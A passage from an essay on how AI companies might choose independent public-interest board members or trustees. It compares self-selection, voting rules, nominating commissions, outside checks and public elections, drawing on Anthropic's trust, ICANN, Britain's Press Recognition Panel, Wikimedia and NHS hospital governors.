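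A supervisor's influence also varies over time. OpenAI made twenty concessions when it needed something from the two states. Between deals, an attorney general's main powers are the right to be told about changes and the ability to threaten a lawsuit, and a successor elected on other issues may not use either.

### What self-selection has going for it

The main attraction is that no government official takes part in the choice. The Supreme Court's recent rulings on the president's power to dismiss officials don't apply to a private body that chooses its own members, and a new administration has no vacancy to fill. Investors can't easily influence the choice either. A fund that buys a tenth of Anthropic's listed shares gains no vote on who becomes a trustee.

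Letting members choose their successors also helps to preserve a mission. Anthropic's trust is a "purpose trust", which exists to achieve a stated aim and has no particular beneficiaries, and its trustees must use their powers for that aim. People who have spent years working out what "the long-term benefit of humanity" requires in practice are well placed to recognise others who take it seriously. They can also approach candidates who would not apply or stand for election.

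All this depends on the sitting members being the right people, because self-selection preserves a poor membership as effectively as a good one.

### The founders' first choices and later drift

Anthropic's board picked the first five trustees, and every later trustee was chosen by those five or by people they chose. The direct influence of the board's first choice has faded quickly, since by October 2026 only the chair, Neil Buddy Shah, remained from the original group. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*, reports that Cuéllar left in August for an executive job at Anthropic, and that one seat was still empty after Stubbs joined in October.

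The founders' friends have not simply stayed on as members of the trust. But this turnover doesn't show that the trust has become more independent of the founders, because the company comments on every candidate.

The trust's five original members included Paul Christiano, who founded a research centre on AI alignment (getting AI systems to do what people intend). None of the four trustees serving in late October came from that field, although Anthropic's registration statement still lists AI safety first among the trustees' areas of expertise. Mowshowitz thinks the trust looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety body.

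An economist and a security expert may suit the trust better than another AI researcher would, since its purpose is to balance profit against the interests of everyone the company affects. The trustees may also fill the empty seat with a safety specialist. But if Mowshowitz is right that the trust is drifting from its purpose, it is hard to say who outside it would correct this. According to the lawyers' account on the Harvard forum, the company and groups of large, long-standing stockholders have the right to enforce the trust's terms in court. A big enough majority of stockholders can also change the trust without the trustees' consent. The trustees are supposed to weigh the interests of the company and its stockholders against the public's, but nobody who represents the public has either right.

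### How three trustees can take over

The body can drift even when all its members act in good faith and nobody directs the change. A small group can also take it over deliberately, and the voting rule determines how hard that is.

Suppose Calder AI replaces its panel of academics with five trustees who choose their own successors by simple majority. One trustee leaves, and the other four vote on a replacement. Three of the four are old colleagues who agree about most things. Their votes are a majority, so they can choose whomever they want. They choose another colleague, which gives the group four of the five seats.

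From then on, the group can't lose control. Whoever leaves next, at least three of the four remaining trustees belong to the group, and three votes are enough to fill the seat. The group replaces its own members as they retire, and takes the only outsider's seat when that person leaves. Three trustees who sincerely believe that their colleagues are the best candidates will get the same result without any plotting.

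A group that holds three of the five seats can lose its majority if one of its own members leaves first, because the remaining four split two against two and neither side can fill the seat. But if the rules let departing trustees vote on their successors, a detail a designer could easily miss, the group always has three votes out of five and can keep its majority forever.

Vacancies make a takeover easier. The table assumes that the rules count only the votes of trustees in office.

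| Trustees voting | Simple majority | Two-thirds | Unanimity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 (two empty seats out of five) | 2 can fill a seat, 2 can block | 2 can fill, 2 can block | 3 can fill, 1 can block |
| 4 (one empty seat out of five) | 3 can fill, 2 can block | 3 can fill, 2 can block | 4 can fill, 1 can block |
| 8 (one empty seat out of nine) | 5 can fill, 4 can block | 6 can fill, 3 can block | 8 can fill, 1 can block |

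Anthropic's trust had only three members both when it chose Bernanke in July 2026 and when it chose Stubbs in October. If it decides by a simple majority of those in office, two members who agreed could have made both appointments, choosing half of the body that elects most of Anthropic's board. There is no sign that anyone at the trust has tried to take it over, but requiring a majority of all seats, including empty ones, would stop two members of a five-seat trust from making appointments alone, because each appointment would need three votes.

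When four members of a five-member body vote to fill the fifth seat, a two-thirds rule offers no more protection than a simple majority, because both require three votes. The only stricter rule is unanimity.

Unanimity does stop the three colleagues at Calder from filling seats on their own, because every appointment also needs the vote of the fourth trustee, who is outside their circle. However, the fourth trustee can now refuse everybody. The seat then stays empty, and the four trustees can split evenly over which directors to elect. If others leave, the trustee who refuses holds a larger share of the vote, as one of three and later perhaps one of two. Trustees can also trade votes, each side approving the other's weak candidate to get its own through. A unanimity rule therefore needs a fallback for when the trustees can't agree.

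A larger body has better voting rules to choose from. With nine trustees, eight vote on a vacancy, and a two-thirds rule requires six of them, so a group of five can't fill the seat alone and no single trustee can block an appointment. But finding nine suitable people is difficult. Anthropic's trust has only five seats, and at least one was empty the whole time between July and late October 2026.

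No voting rule helps, though, when the trustees already think alike. If they all come from the same circle, they will easily meet even a unanimity requirement. The only remedy is to let someone outside the body challenge its choices.

### The Dutch structure regime

The Netherlands required this kind of outside check at its largest companies for more than thirty years. Large Dutch companies often have a management board that runs the business and a supervisory board of outsiders that oversees the managers and can veto some of their decisions. Under the "structure regime", a set of rules dating from 1971, supervisory boards chose their own members.

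Eurofound, the EU agency for research on working life, calls the method "controlled co-option" and traces it to a compromise between political parties, employers and unions. When a seat fell vacant, the shareholders' meeting and the works council, which employees elect, could each suggest candidates. The supervisory board chose whom to propose, and either body could object. If one did, the board could take the dispute to the Enterprise Chamber, a specialised part of the Amsterdam Court of Appeal.

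Neither the shareholders nor the employees could appoint board members, so members did not owe their seats to either side. They had to serve the company as a whole, which made them quite similar to public-interest members. If someone objected to a candidate, the board had to persuade a judge or find another one. Three members who kept appointing their friends would eventually have had to defend one of them in court.

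This protection only works if people use it. The Dutch social affairs ministry was concerned that works councils were neglecting their legal rights, including the right to recommend supervisory board members, and commissioned research into the reasons. The system also seems to have had only a modest effect on employees' influence. The website worker-participation.eu describes their interests as "only very indirectly represented" on Dutch supervisory boards. That would be a serious flaw in a system for representing employees, but it is closer to an advantage in one meant to produce independent members.

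Parliament ended the self-selection in 2004. Under the new rules, according to Eurofound, the supervisory board nominates a candidate and the shareholders' meeting makes the appointment. Shareholders and the works council can still suggest candidates. If the shareholders reject a nominee, the board has to propose someone else, whereas before they could only object and leave the decision to the court. Eurofound also reports that the works council lost its right to object. The rules took effect that October for companies with at least 100 employees and €16 million in shareholders' equity.

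An AI company shouldn't copy the 2004 version for its public-interest seats, because it would give investors the final say over members who are meant to be independent of them. The 1971 version is more promising, but the right to object should go at least partly to an outside institution with no stake in the company. Shareholders and employees already have plenty of ways to make themselves heard at Anthropic and OpenAI, and neither group represents the public.

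Somebody would then have to rule on the objections. American judges might refuse to choose a company's trustees, but deciding whether a nominee meets written criteria is much closer to their normal work, and the charter could send the question to an arbitrator instead. The criteria would have to be specific, because an arbitrator can't apply a rule that trustees must have "sound judgment." A rule barring anyone who has worked with two or more sitting trustees in the past ten years could have stopped the three colleagues at Calder.

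## Using a nominating commission or outside institutions

Under the old Dutch rules, outsiders could object to a candidate the supervisory board had already picked. A nominating commission also lets outsiders run the search. The commission, which is separate from both the board and the government, looks for candidates, interviews them, and either fills the seat itself or draws up a list from which someone else must choose.

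As Calder AI's panel of three academics showed, such a commission is only as independent as the people who appoint it.

### Choosing a member or drawing up a list

Many companies would more readily accept a commission that only draws up a shortlist, because their directors or trustees would keep some say over whom they work with. But a shortlist can leave those directors or trustees with more control over the appointment than it seems to.

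Suppose Calder's founder may pick from the commission's list and wants someone who will defer to management. Suppose also that a quarter of the qualified candidates would defer, and that the founder can identify them but the commission can't. If the commission sends one name, the founder has a 25 percent chance of getting a deferential member. With three names, the chance that at least one is deferential is 1 − 0.75³, or about 58 percent, and with five it is about 76 percent. Each added name therefore shifts power from the commission to the founder, although the list still keeps out the founder's unqualified friends.

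Under Britain's *Royal Charter on Self-Regulation of the Press* (October 2013), a regulator that wants official recognition must leave the choice of its board to an appointment panel. The panel may nominate only as many people as there are vacancies, and the board must accept them all, so it cannot choose among the nominees. A trust like Anthropic's could get the same result by promising in advance to elect whomever a commission names.

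### ICANN's Nominating Committee

The best-documented commission of this kind is the Nominating Committee of the Internet Corporation for Assigned Names and Numbers (ICANN), a California nonprofit that coordinates the names and numbers computers use to find each other on the internet. ICANN has had the committee since 2002, two years after it tried electing some directors by public vote.

ICANN's *Bylaws for Internet Corporation for Assigned Names and Numbers* let the committee fill eight of the board's sixteen voting seats. Groups that represent particular parts of the internet world nominate seven more directors, and ICANN's president holds the last seat. The Empowered Community, a body through which the main groups act together, must appoint everyone the committee nominates, but it can remove them later without giving a reason.

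Eighteen delegates vote on the committee.

| Who sends delegates | Votes |
|---|---|
| Companies and other groups concerned with generic domains such as .com | 7 |
| The committee for individual internet users | 5 |
| Organisations that hand out internet addresses | 1 |
| Managers of national domains | 1 |
| Security advisers | 1 |
| Operators of the internet's root servers | 1 |
| The Internet Engineering Task Force, which writes technical standards | 1 |
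| The committee of governments | 1 |

If the delegates decide by simple majority, filling a seat takes ten votes, more than any one group has. The seven delegates in the first row come from six constituencies that often want different things, and even together they would need three more votes. The board appoints the committee's chair, who has no vote. ICANN's employees and paid consultants can't serve on the committee. Delegates can't take a board seat while they are on the committee, and they can't serve two committee terms in a row. These rules make it hard for delegates to use the committee to promote themselves or an employer.

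ICANN bars from its board anyone who holds elected office, and anyone whose main job for a government or treaty organisation is to develop or influence public policy. A physicist at a national laboratory could presumably still serve. Governments instead have a non-voting liaison who can attend and speak at board meetings and read the directors' papers.

Governments have also gained a small part in choosing directors. ICANN's *Nominating Committee* sets out an older version of the rules, which gave governments only a non-voting seat on the committee. They may now send one of its eighteen voting delegates. One vote in eighteen doesn't amount to political appointment, but it lets an official see the names of people who applied in confidence, and a government that disliked an applicant could lobby the other delegates. An AI company that wanted to hear from officials could ask them what skills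 the board needs without showing them the candidates' names.

### How the committee searches, and what reviewers thought of it

Brown, Engle and Rafert (2018), in *Independent Review of the ICANN Nominating Committee*, describe a search that takes most of a year. The 2017 committee met in November, took applications from January to March, and cut the field in stages. An outside consultant interviewed 20 to 25 board candidates by telephone. Pairs of delegates then looked into the more promising ones, and about ten came to an interview in June. The committee chose by early July, checked the selected candidates' backgrounds and announced them in September. In a typical year, the committee chose three directors.

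The delegates used to rank candidates by their average score, which let a delegate ruin the chances of a rival group's favourite by giving a zero. They later switched to the median, the middle score, which a single extreme score barely moves.

The reviewers interviewed more than 60 people and surveyed 85, about 60 percent of whom rated the committee effective or very effective. Some people considered it imperfect but still the best available way to stop the board from perpetuating itself. But nearly all of the people interviewed or surveyed had some connection with ICANN, and the reviewers did not assess individual directors' performance. The results show that the committee had a fairly good reputation among insiders, which is weaker evidence than a comparison of the directors it chose with the others.

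People doubted whether the delegates put the wider public first. The bylaws require delegates to be neutral, but most come from groups with a stake in ICANN's decisions. Six of the eighteen current delegates represent commercial interests such as domain sellers, internet providers and trademark owners, while consumer and civil-society groups choose one. An AI company that copied this system exactly would give delegate seats to its cloud suppliers, its largest customers and perhaps its rivals.

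The committee was also rather amateurish. At the time, its members served one-year terms, and one of the reviewers said in a discussion recorded by ICANNWiki that each new committee had "reinvented the wheel". Brown and colleagues recommended training, written procedures and two-year terms. They also thought the rules shielding the committee from the board's influence generally did more harm than good, because the committee often did not know what skills the board was missing.

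That last finding is awkward for anyone who wants an independent commission, but a board can describe the skills it lacks without suggesting candidates. If it has to publish the description, outsiders can check whether the board tailored it to a particular friend.

ICANN took years to act on the advice. It announced the final version of the review, with 27 recommendations, in June 2018 (ICANN, 2018). The group implementing them delivered its last report four years later, and ICANN's *Draft Bylaws Playbook* (2025) dates the changes to the committee's membership and terms to October 2023. A company whose technology changes every few months could not wait five years to fix its selection process.

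One recommendation was that ICANN decide whether it wanted "independent directors", what the phrase meant, and how many seats to reserve for them. The question was still open sixteen years after the committee began work. According to ICANNWiki, a group that commented on the draft objected that directors new to ICANN usually spend the first half of their term learning how it works. With three-year terms, that is eighteen months. Public-interest members at an AI company would have at least as much to learn, which is a reason to train them before they take their seats.

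### Britain's Press Recognition Panel

ICANN spreads the power to appoint its commission among many interested groups. Britain tried to find people with no interest at all.

After newspapers were caught hacking into people's voicemail, a judge, Lord Justice Leveson, led an inquiry into the press. He recommended that newspapers set up their own independent regulator, and that a second body check whether the regulator was independent. That second body, the Press Recognition Panel, has no power over newspapers and was meant to be free from political control.

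The charter set out three steps for choosing the Panel's first members. The Commissioner for Public Appointments, who normally checks that ministers fill public posts fairly, appointed a committee. The committee chose the chair, and the committee and chair then chose the other members together. Inforrm's *News Royal Charter Press Recognition Panel to begin on 3 November 2014* (2014) describes an open competition that ended with the barrister David Wolfe as chair and five other members.

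Neither the committee nor the Panel may include a newspaper publisher, anyone else involved in publishing news in Britain, a minister, or a member of the House of Commons or the devolved legislatures. Members of the House of Lords are barred if they have had an official party affiliation in the past five years. Serving editors may not join the committee, and nobody who has ever edited a relevant publication may join the Panel.

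The charter is stricter about the Panel's employees, who may not be civil servants or former members of any British legislature. A retired cabinet minister who had left Parliament could therefore chair the Panel but not work in its office. This looks like an oversight, and it shows why a designer should test a list of exclusions against specific people.

The committee made only the first appointments. Since then, the Panel's members have chosen their own successors, and an appointment is valid only if the Commissioner has confirmed in writing that the process was "fair, open and merit-based". Like the Dutch system, this is self-selection with an outside check, but here the Commissioner reviews the appointment process rather than the person chosen.

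In practice the check is light. Owen (2024), then interim chief executive of the Civil Service Commission, used the Commissioner's delegated powers to approve two appointments eighteen days after the Panel asked. Owen had considered the Panel's own reasons for thinking the process fair, read the information pack for candidates, and confirmed that nobody had complained. The Panel may well have run an excellent search, but the same review would probably also have approved one whose winner had been agreed beforehand. An AI company that wanted this kind of check should let the certifier see the applications and speak to rejected candidates.

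### How well the charter kept ministers out

Newspapers never accepted that the Panel was independent. InPublishing's *The 'Yes, Minister' Recognition Panel* reports the objections of the Newspaper Society, an industry group: the Commissioner could not begin until a minister had asked in writing for the extra work, and depended on government money to do it. David Normington, the Commissioner at the time, replied that many state-funded regulators still work independently.

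The industry had an interest in discrediting the Panel, but its point about the chain is fair. Ministers also propose the Commissioner. In June 2026 a minister wrote to a parliamentary committee about the government's preferred candidate, according to UK Parliament's *Pre-appointment Hearing* (2026). A government that wanted a friendlier Panel would have to appoint a pliable Commissioner and then wait for vacancies, and even then the Commissioner could only reject flawed searches. The risk is small, but anyone who wants no government involvement would need a different certifier.

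The charter itself is very hard to change, harder than the rules of most private companies. DCMS's *Leveson Report* (2013), the government's page for the final text, records that the leaders of all three main parties had agreed to it. Ministers can usually arrange to amend a royal charter without a vote in Parliament. Changing this one requires the support of two-thirds of those voting in each house of Parliament, or in the Scottish Parliament for matters within its powers, and the unanimous agreement of the Panel's members.

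Politicians made the Panel less important without touching its charter. The system relied on section 40 of a 2013 law, under which publishers outside a recognised regulator would have had to pay both sides' costs in libel and privacy cases, even when they won. No government brought section 40 into force. The *Media Act 2024* repealed it by an ordinary majority, which removed the main reason for a newspaper to join a recognised regulator. Ponsford described this as the end of the threat of state-backed regulation in *Media Bill passed protecting public service broadcasters and repealing Section 40*.

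The Panel had little to supervise even before that. Mayhew (2019) reports in *Press Recognition Panel chairman reasserts body's independence in letter to Government* that it has recognised one regulator, Impress, which covered about 100 mostly small titles in 2019. Most newspapers belong to a rival that refuses to apply for recognition. Impress paid the Panel £220,000 a year, while the Panel spent £700,000 in the year to March 2017. It had started with £3 million from the Treasury. In 2018 the Treasury classified the Panel as part of the Justice Ministry for accounting purposes, and Wolfe apparently learned this from the state auditor months later.

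In October 2026, the Panel was still collecting evidence on press regulation, and no minister had chosen its members. An AI company could similarly leave the selection of its public-interest members alone but move the important decisions elsewhere, as the Union Pacific's directors did with their executive committee. Along with good rules for selecting members, a company needs rules that protect their powers and budget.

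### Thomson Reuters and Meta

Thomson Reuters, which owns the Reuters news agency, shows that a private company can get eminent outsiders to help choose the trustees who protect the agency. When Reuters sold shares to the public in 1984, it created a separate company, now called the Thomson Reuters Founders Share Company, to hold a single "founders share". The trustees of that company can use the share to stop a buyer from gaining control if that would threaten the agency's independence and freedom from bias. They do not elect the directors of Thomson Reuters.

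A nomination committee proposes new trustees. Thomson Reuters has described the committee in its annual reports as including two current or former judges of the European Court of Human Rights, representatives of press associations in Britain, Australia and New Zealand, and people from the company's own board. The judges have no commercial stake in the news business and don't answer to any one government. Their standing also makes it embarrassing for other committee members to propose a crony.

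In 2007 the Reuters trustees chose not to use their veto and let the Thomson family's holding company take a majority of the combined business, far above the usual ownership limit. They may have been right, since Reuters was the weaker company and the buyer accepted Reuters's principles. Still, careful selection alone did not produce trustees who would refuse a large deal.

An AI company could copy the judges' role quite easily. Two retired judges on a seven-member commission would bring experience in weighing evidence about people, and they would not need to know much about AI if other commissioners did.

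Meta's Oversight Board reviews decisions to remove or keep posts on Facebook and Instagram, and its rulings on individual posts bind the company. When Meta set up the board in 2020, it chose the first four co-chairs and then selected the other initial members with them. The company's influence was therefore strongest at the beginning, as it was at Anthropic.

The later selection process is more open. According to *How to design an AI ethics board* (Schuett, Reuel and Carlier, 2023), a committee of the Oversight Board's own members proposes new ones, and anyone can suggest a candidate. Members serve three-year terms and can be renewed twice. However, the trustees who formally appoint them owe their positions to Meta. If Meta wanted a more agreeable Oversight Board, it would probably start with the trustees, who are little known outside the company.

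Schuett and colleagues favour a special committee to choose a body's first members, because poor initial appointments can end the body. In 2019, Google appointed two controversial people to an AI advisory council. Staff petitioned to remove them, and Google closed the council a week after announcing it. An outside commission might have made the same mistake, but it would have had more time to consult people about the nominees, and the company could have lost a nominee without closing the council.

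In *What AI Companies Can Learn from the Oversight Board*, Yoshino and Lemos (2026), both current members of that board, argue that AI companies should go further by letting overseers control their own membership and giving them funding the company can't take back. They count more than 200 binding decisions and say Meta has wholly or partly adopted about 75 percent of the Board's other recommendations. That is a respectable record, although the count is the Board's own and covers the moderation of posts, where Meta gives up little by complying. Their advice on membership also favours people in their position, and it would bring back the problem of members who keep appointing their friends. Outside funding works better when combined with outside selection of members.

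### Whether commissions remove politics

Supporters of nominating commissions usually say that they replace politics with merit. American states have tested this for decades in choosing judges.

Missouri began using a nominating commission to choose judges in 1940, and many states copied it. For the state's higher courts, a seven-member commission considers applicants and sends three names to the governor, who must pick one. The state's lawyers elect three of the commission's members, the governor appoints three people who are not lawyers, and a state supreme court judge chairs it. Voters later decide whether to keep the new judge. If a company used this system for board seats, the governor's choice would make it political appointment, but studies of the system still show what the commissions do.

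The best evidence that nominating commissions raise quality comes from Elliott Ash and Bentley MacLeod's 2021 paper, *Reducing Partisanship in Judicial Elections Can Improve Judge Quality*. The paper covers state supreme courts from 1947 to 1994, when many states changed how they chose judges. After a change, judges selected under the old and new rules sat on the same court and heard the same kinds of cases, so the comparison is fairly clean. Judges in later cases cited opinions by judges chosen through commissions or non-partisan elections more often than opinions by judges who had won partisan elections.

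This suggests that taking parties out of the process helps. The improvement appeared with both commissions and non-partisan elections, so it doesn't show that a commission is better. Citations also measure the quality of legal writing, and a judge can write well without being independent.

Other studies find that political influence has shifted rather than disappeared. In *The Politics of Merit Selection* (2009), Brian Fitzpatrick found that more of the people nominated by commissions in Missouri and Tennessee leaned towards the Democrats than towards the Republicans. He argued that giving lawyers so much influence may simply bring judges closer to lawyers' views. Two states are a small sample, and the pattern could partly reflect who applied.

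*The Politics of Selecting the Bench from the Bar* (2017), by Adam Bonica and Maya Sen, uses campaign donations to estimate the political views of nearly half a million lawyers and judges. It finds that judges were more conservative than the lawyers from whom they are drawn, which suggests that ideology plays a part in selection. Ideology mattered more where politicians appointed judges or parties contested elections. Judges chosen by commissions should therefore resemble the legal profession more closely. Whether that counts as less political depends on one's view of the profession, which in America is to the left of the public.

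A politician can also gain control of the commission. Florida's governor used to appoint three of the nine members of each judicial nominating commission, the state bar appointed three, and those six chose the rest. A 2001 law let the governor appoint all nine, four of them from lists supplied by the bar, which the governor can reject. The commissions kept their name and procedures, but the governor now appoints the people who nominate candidates and then chooses the judge from their nominees.

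On this evidence, commissions reduce the influence of political parties and replace it with the commissioners' own outlook. At an AI company, a commission full of machine-learning researchers would probably choose members who share the field's assumptions about how fast to build and which dangers matter. Those members could be sincere and free of government influence but still be a poor check on the industry they came from.

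### Which institutions could nominate

A company therefore needs to draw its commissioners from a mix of institutions. The table compares four kinds. No AI company seems to have publicly asked such institutions to do this, so the last column is partly guesswork.

| Nominator | Expertise | Dependence on AI companies or government | Willingness to serve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific academies | Strong on technical evidence, weaker on running a company | Often heavy dependence on government | Fairly likely, since they already choose expert panels |
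| Universities | Very broad | Government grants, plus gifts and research money from AI companies | Mixed, because leaders avoid controversy |
| Professional bodies | Strong on standards and professional ethics | Mostly members' fees, but many computing members work for AI companies | Likely if the task is small and well defined |
| Civil-society groups | Strong on harm to users and the public, uneven on technology | Varies, with some money from AI investors | Many would want a voice, but some would refuse to lend the company their name |

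Academies are a natural choice because they are used to judging experts, but they may depend on government money. The American National Academies are private, yet they have long relied on federal agencies for much of their income, and they cut staff in 2025 after agencies cancelled contracts. Even if an academy, rather than the president, appointed members of an AI company's board, the president might still have a good deal of influence over the academy.

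Universities have the same difficulty. In 2025 the Trump administration froze more than $2 billion in grants to Harvard after the university refused its demands, some of which concerned how Harvard was run. Public universities also often have politically appointed governors, as in the Calder example. A university's law or medical faculty might be a better nominator than its president, who has to think about the whole budget.

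Professional bodies are less exposed to government. A society of computer scientists has expertise in the subject, but a large AI company employs many of the society's members and may hire more. Societies of actuaries, engineers who certify bridges, or doctors who run clinical trials have hardly any reason to please an AI company. Their members know less about AI, but they have more experience refusing to approve something that a client badly wants.

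Civil-society groups are the most likely to represent people harmed by AI systems, but their funding needs the closest scrutiny. Dustin Moskovitz, an early investor in Anthropic, is the main funder of Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, which pays for a large share of AI safety research. The researchers it supports may be independent, but if several of them sat on Anthropic's commission, people would reasonably question their independence. A nominating group should therefore have to disclose any large donor who holds shares in the company.

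Persuading institutions to take part may be harder than choosing them. Governments had a seat on ICANN's nominating committee for years but, as Brown and colleagues note, left it empty. An institution that nominates someone to an AI company's commission gets little benefit and may be blamed for a bad appointment. It would help to limit the job, for example to naming one commissioner every three years, and to have the company cover the institution's legal costs from a fund it can't withdraw.

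Calder could build a commission of seven along these lines. Two academies, two professional bodies from outside computing and two civil-society groups would name one commissioner each, and those six would add a retired judge. If filling a seat took five votes, the four commissioners from any two kinds of institution could not fill it on their own, and the two from any one kind could not block a candidate. The institutions could not recall their commissioners, which would protect a commissioner whose academy came under pressure from Washington. Because any of the six institutions might decline to take part, Calder's charter would have to name substitutes in advance, or the founder would end up choosing them.

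## Letting the public choose, by ballot or by lot

Calder AI's seven-member commission would keep the founder and the governor from choosing the public-interest member. But most people don't belong to any of the six institutions that name the commission's members. A company could instead let the public choose, either in an election or through a randomly chosen panel. Elections have been tried for longer, and the results haven't been very encouraging.

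### Who would vote

A national election starts from a list of citizens. An AI company has no equivalent, and every group it might use instead has drawbacks.

Users are the easiest to reach because they already have accounts. But they chose the product, while someone whose job application a model rejected may never have used it. The company also decides who can have an account and can message every user just before the vote.

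Starting in 2009, Facebook let users vote on policy changes and promised to follow the result if 30 percent of active users took part. By the last vote, in December 2012, it had roughly a billion users, so a binding result required about 300 million votes, roughly twice as many as Americans cast in a presidential election. About 670,000 people voted. Nearly nine in ten of them opposed the changes, which included ending user votes, and Facebook went ahead anyway.

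An election among the residents of one country would be easier to run, since electoral rolls already exist. However, political parties would probably back candidates, so a politician's ally could win the seat without any official appointing them. People in other countries would have no vote, even though the company sells its systems worldwide. Giving a vote to everyone the company affects would be harder, though it sounds fairest, because for a widely used AI system that could be most of humanity, and no list of those people exists.

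The company also has to check that each voter is a real person who votes only once. Software can now open accounts, pass many of the tests meant to stop it, and write convincingly under thousands of names. Charging a fee offers limited protection. The Organization for Transformative Works (OTW), a nonprofit that runs a large fan-fiction archive, gives a vote to people who donate at least $10. In its 2025 board election, 2,197 of 15,138 eligible members voted, according to OTW (2025). Someone could have outvoted all of them with 2,200 fake memberships for about $22,000, which is very little money for influence over a leading AI company.

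Checking passports would be more reliable, but it would exclude people without papers and put off those who don't want to send an AI company their documents. Iris scans avoid the paperwork, but the best-known scheme, World, comes from a company that Sam Altman co-founded, so OpenAI could hardly use it to elect the people who oversee him.

### ICANN's worldwide election

ICANN faced these problems in 2000, when it let internet users elect five of its nineteen directors. Its board had first wanted users to elect a council that would choose the directors. The board changed its mind after campaign groups objected at a meeting in Cairo, according to the *Report on the Global, On-Line, Direct Elections* by the Carter Center, which normally observes national elections.

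Anyone with an email address and a postal address could register for free. ICANN then sent each applicant a code by post, which they had to enter online before they could vote. It expected 20,000 applicants at most and got 158,000. Its server could not handle the traffic in the final days, and an unknown number of people gave up. Many letters never arrived, partly because ICANN addressed them all in the Latin alphabet. About 76,000 people activated their memberships, and 34,035 voted.

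Each region elected one director. The figures come from ICANN (2000).

| Region | Members | Votes | Turnout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asia, Australia and Pacific | 38,397 | 17,745 | 46% |
| Europe | 23,519 | 11,309 | 48% |
| North America | 10,694 | 3,449 | 32% |
| Latin America and Caribbean | 3,571 | 1,402 | 39% |
| Africa | 321 | 130 | 41% |

Overall turnout was 45 percent, while the firm that ran the vote said private elections of this type usually drew 13 to 18 percent. But these voters had all gone to some trouble to register, and they were a tiny fraction of the hundreds of millions of people then online. Sixty-six votes were enough for a majority in Africa, where each vote counted for about 136 times as much as one in the Asian region. ICANN accepted this imbalance because a single worldwide ballot might have left Africa and Latin America without a director.

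Registration depended heavily on national campaigns. German media covered the election closely, and far more Germans registered than other Europeans. In Japan, China, Korea and Taiwan, media coverage, much of it apparently state-sponsored, drew in voters. The Carter Center also cites later information from a Japanese group that a corporation and some government agencies had solicited registrations and votes for a Japanese candidate. Governments had no formal role in choosing these directors, but they could influence the result by mobilising voters.

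ICANN refused on privacy grounds to release voters' names, and HPCwire (2000) reports complaints that this prevented effective campaigning. ICANN sensibly wanted to protect voters from junk email and to stop richer candidates from buying an advantage, but its refusal favoured organisations that could already reach large numbers of people.

The Carter Center judged the election acceptable as an experiment but found it "virtually impossible" to assess the integrity of the voters' list. A code sent by post shows that someone receives mail at an address, but one person may control several addresses or register several names at a single address.

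ICANN never held another such election. A study committee under Carl Bildt, a former Swedish prime minister, proposed in 2001 to limit the vote to people who owned domain names, whose details were already on record. The following year ICANN's president, Stuart Lynn, argued that elections by a self-selected group of unknown voters could not work. The board was worried about fraud, cost and capture by organised groups, and turned to its Nominating Committee instead.

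These were serious problems, but the board also had less noble reasons to dislike elections. Karl Auerbach, the director whom North Americans elected, was a persistent critic who sued ICANN in 2002 to see its corporate records and won, so the election had produced at least one director clearly independent of management. A more basic problem was that nobody had settled whom the elected directors were supposed to serve. NAIS (2001), a study by academics and nonprofit groups, describes ICANN as "plagued by a deep confusion" about whom it was meant to represent.

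### Wikimedia's elected trustees

The Wikimedia Foundation, the nonprofit that runs Wikipedia, has a more clearly defined electorate. Its voters are mostly volunteers who have made at least a few hundred edits, including some recent ones. Faking one voter used to take many hours of work, but AI systems that can write passable edits have made it much easier.

The Wikimedia Foundation's board has twelve seats. According to *The election that isn't* (Kolbe, Soni and HaeB, 2025), the board fills five for expertise, reserves one for Wikipedia's co-founder Jimmy Wales, and fills six after a community vote. The vote is officially only a recommendation. In 2020 the board removed the requirement for a community vote from its bylaws, but it continued to hold votes.

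In 2025 volunteers were to elect two board members from six finalists shortlisted by Wikimedia's affiliated organisations. The board normally checked candidates' backgrounds and interviewed them after the vote. On 21 August it decided to do both before the vote, which it postponed by six weeks. A newspaper had recently accused one finalist of being anti-Israel, and she says the article distorted her words. The board adopted a new review policy on 1 October. On 3 October, five days before voting began, it announced a ballot of four names. The ballot left out the finalist in the newspaper story and Lane Rasberry, who had been an editor for more than fifteen years.

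One good argument for checking candidates before the vote is that the board would have had to overrule the voters if it had found a serious problem afterwards. The Wikimedia Foundation (2025) also said it wanted everyone on the ballot to be "ready and able to be seated". But its criteria included a candidate's judgment and discretion, and it did not publicly explain either removal. Rasberry said the board had told him he lacked experience of collective decision-making in the community.

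More than 200 people and 20 Wikimedia groups signed protest petitions, and many promised to boycott the vote. Turnout still held up, and Oltrepier, Bri and Kolbe (2025) report in *Election cycles come and go, and Wikimedia Foundation achieves record revenue* that two of the remaining candidates won the seats.

In July 2026 the board proposed stricter rules for candidates. Among other things, candidates would need at least two years' recent experience in a listed senior role, such as member of a large organisation's board or of a Wikimedia committee. According to *Foundation rejects voluntary recognition of union* (Kolbe, Czarking0 and colleagues, 2026), ordinary volunteers could no longer stand. The board has said it may still refine the rules. Some experience requirement is reasonable, but a sitting board that can both write the requirements and judge candidates' character comes close to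 choosing its own successors.

James Heilman, a former trustee, suggested that an independent group of elected volunteers decide who may stand. The group would have access to confidential information under a secrecy agreement. An AI company that held elections should do something similar, and publish the criteria for candidates before anyone applies.

### Governors in English hospitals

For more than twenty years, elected members of the public in England have had the power to choose hospital directors. NHS foundation trusts, which run many of the country's public hospitals, each have a council of governors. The governors appoint the chair and the other non-executive directors, who sit on the board but do not manage the hospital. Anthropic also has a separate body of outsiders that picks directors, but at the trusts voters elect most of the governors.

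Local residents can join a trust as members and elect governors, and some trusts have a separate group for patients. Staff elect at least three governors. Organisations such as the local council can appoint others, but public and patient governors must be in the majority.

Interest faded quickly. A minister told Parliament in July 2004 that turnout at the first twenty trusts had averaged 52 percent among public voters and 27 percent among patients (Hansard, 2004). In 2013 turnout averaged 20.4 percent across 60 trusts, according to figures published by LSE. Half of that year's 364 elections had no more candidates than places, and 55 of the 595 places stayed empty.

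Turnout was lower at some trusts. The Tavistock and Portman's *Governor Elections since 2012* (2023) records that 279 people, or 7.65 percent of those eligible, voted in the trust's 2017 election. At that turnout, 140 people voting together could have decided the result. The election cost £3,765, or about £13.50 a vote.

The government now wants to abolish the governors. Its Health Bill would remove the requirement for elected councils and let the Secretary of State, a government minister, appoint the chairs and non-executive directors. The government's fact sheet, *Health Bill* (2026), argues that governors duplicate other oversight and that each trust should decide for itself how to listen to patients. The bill had reached committee stage in the House of Lords by late October (Health Foundation, *Briefing*, 2026).

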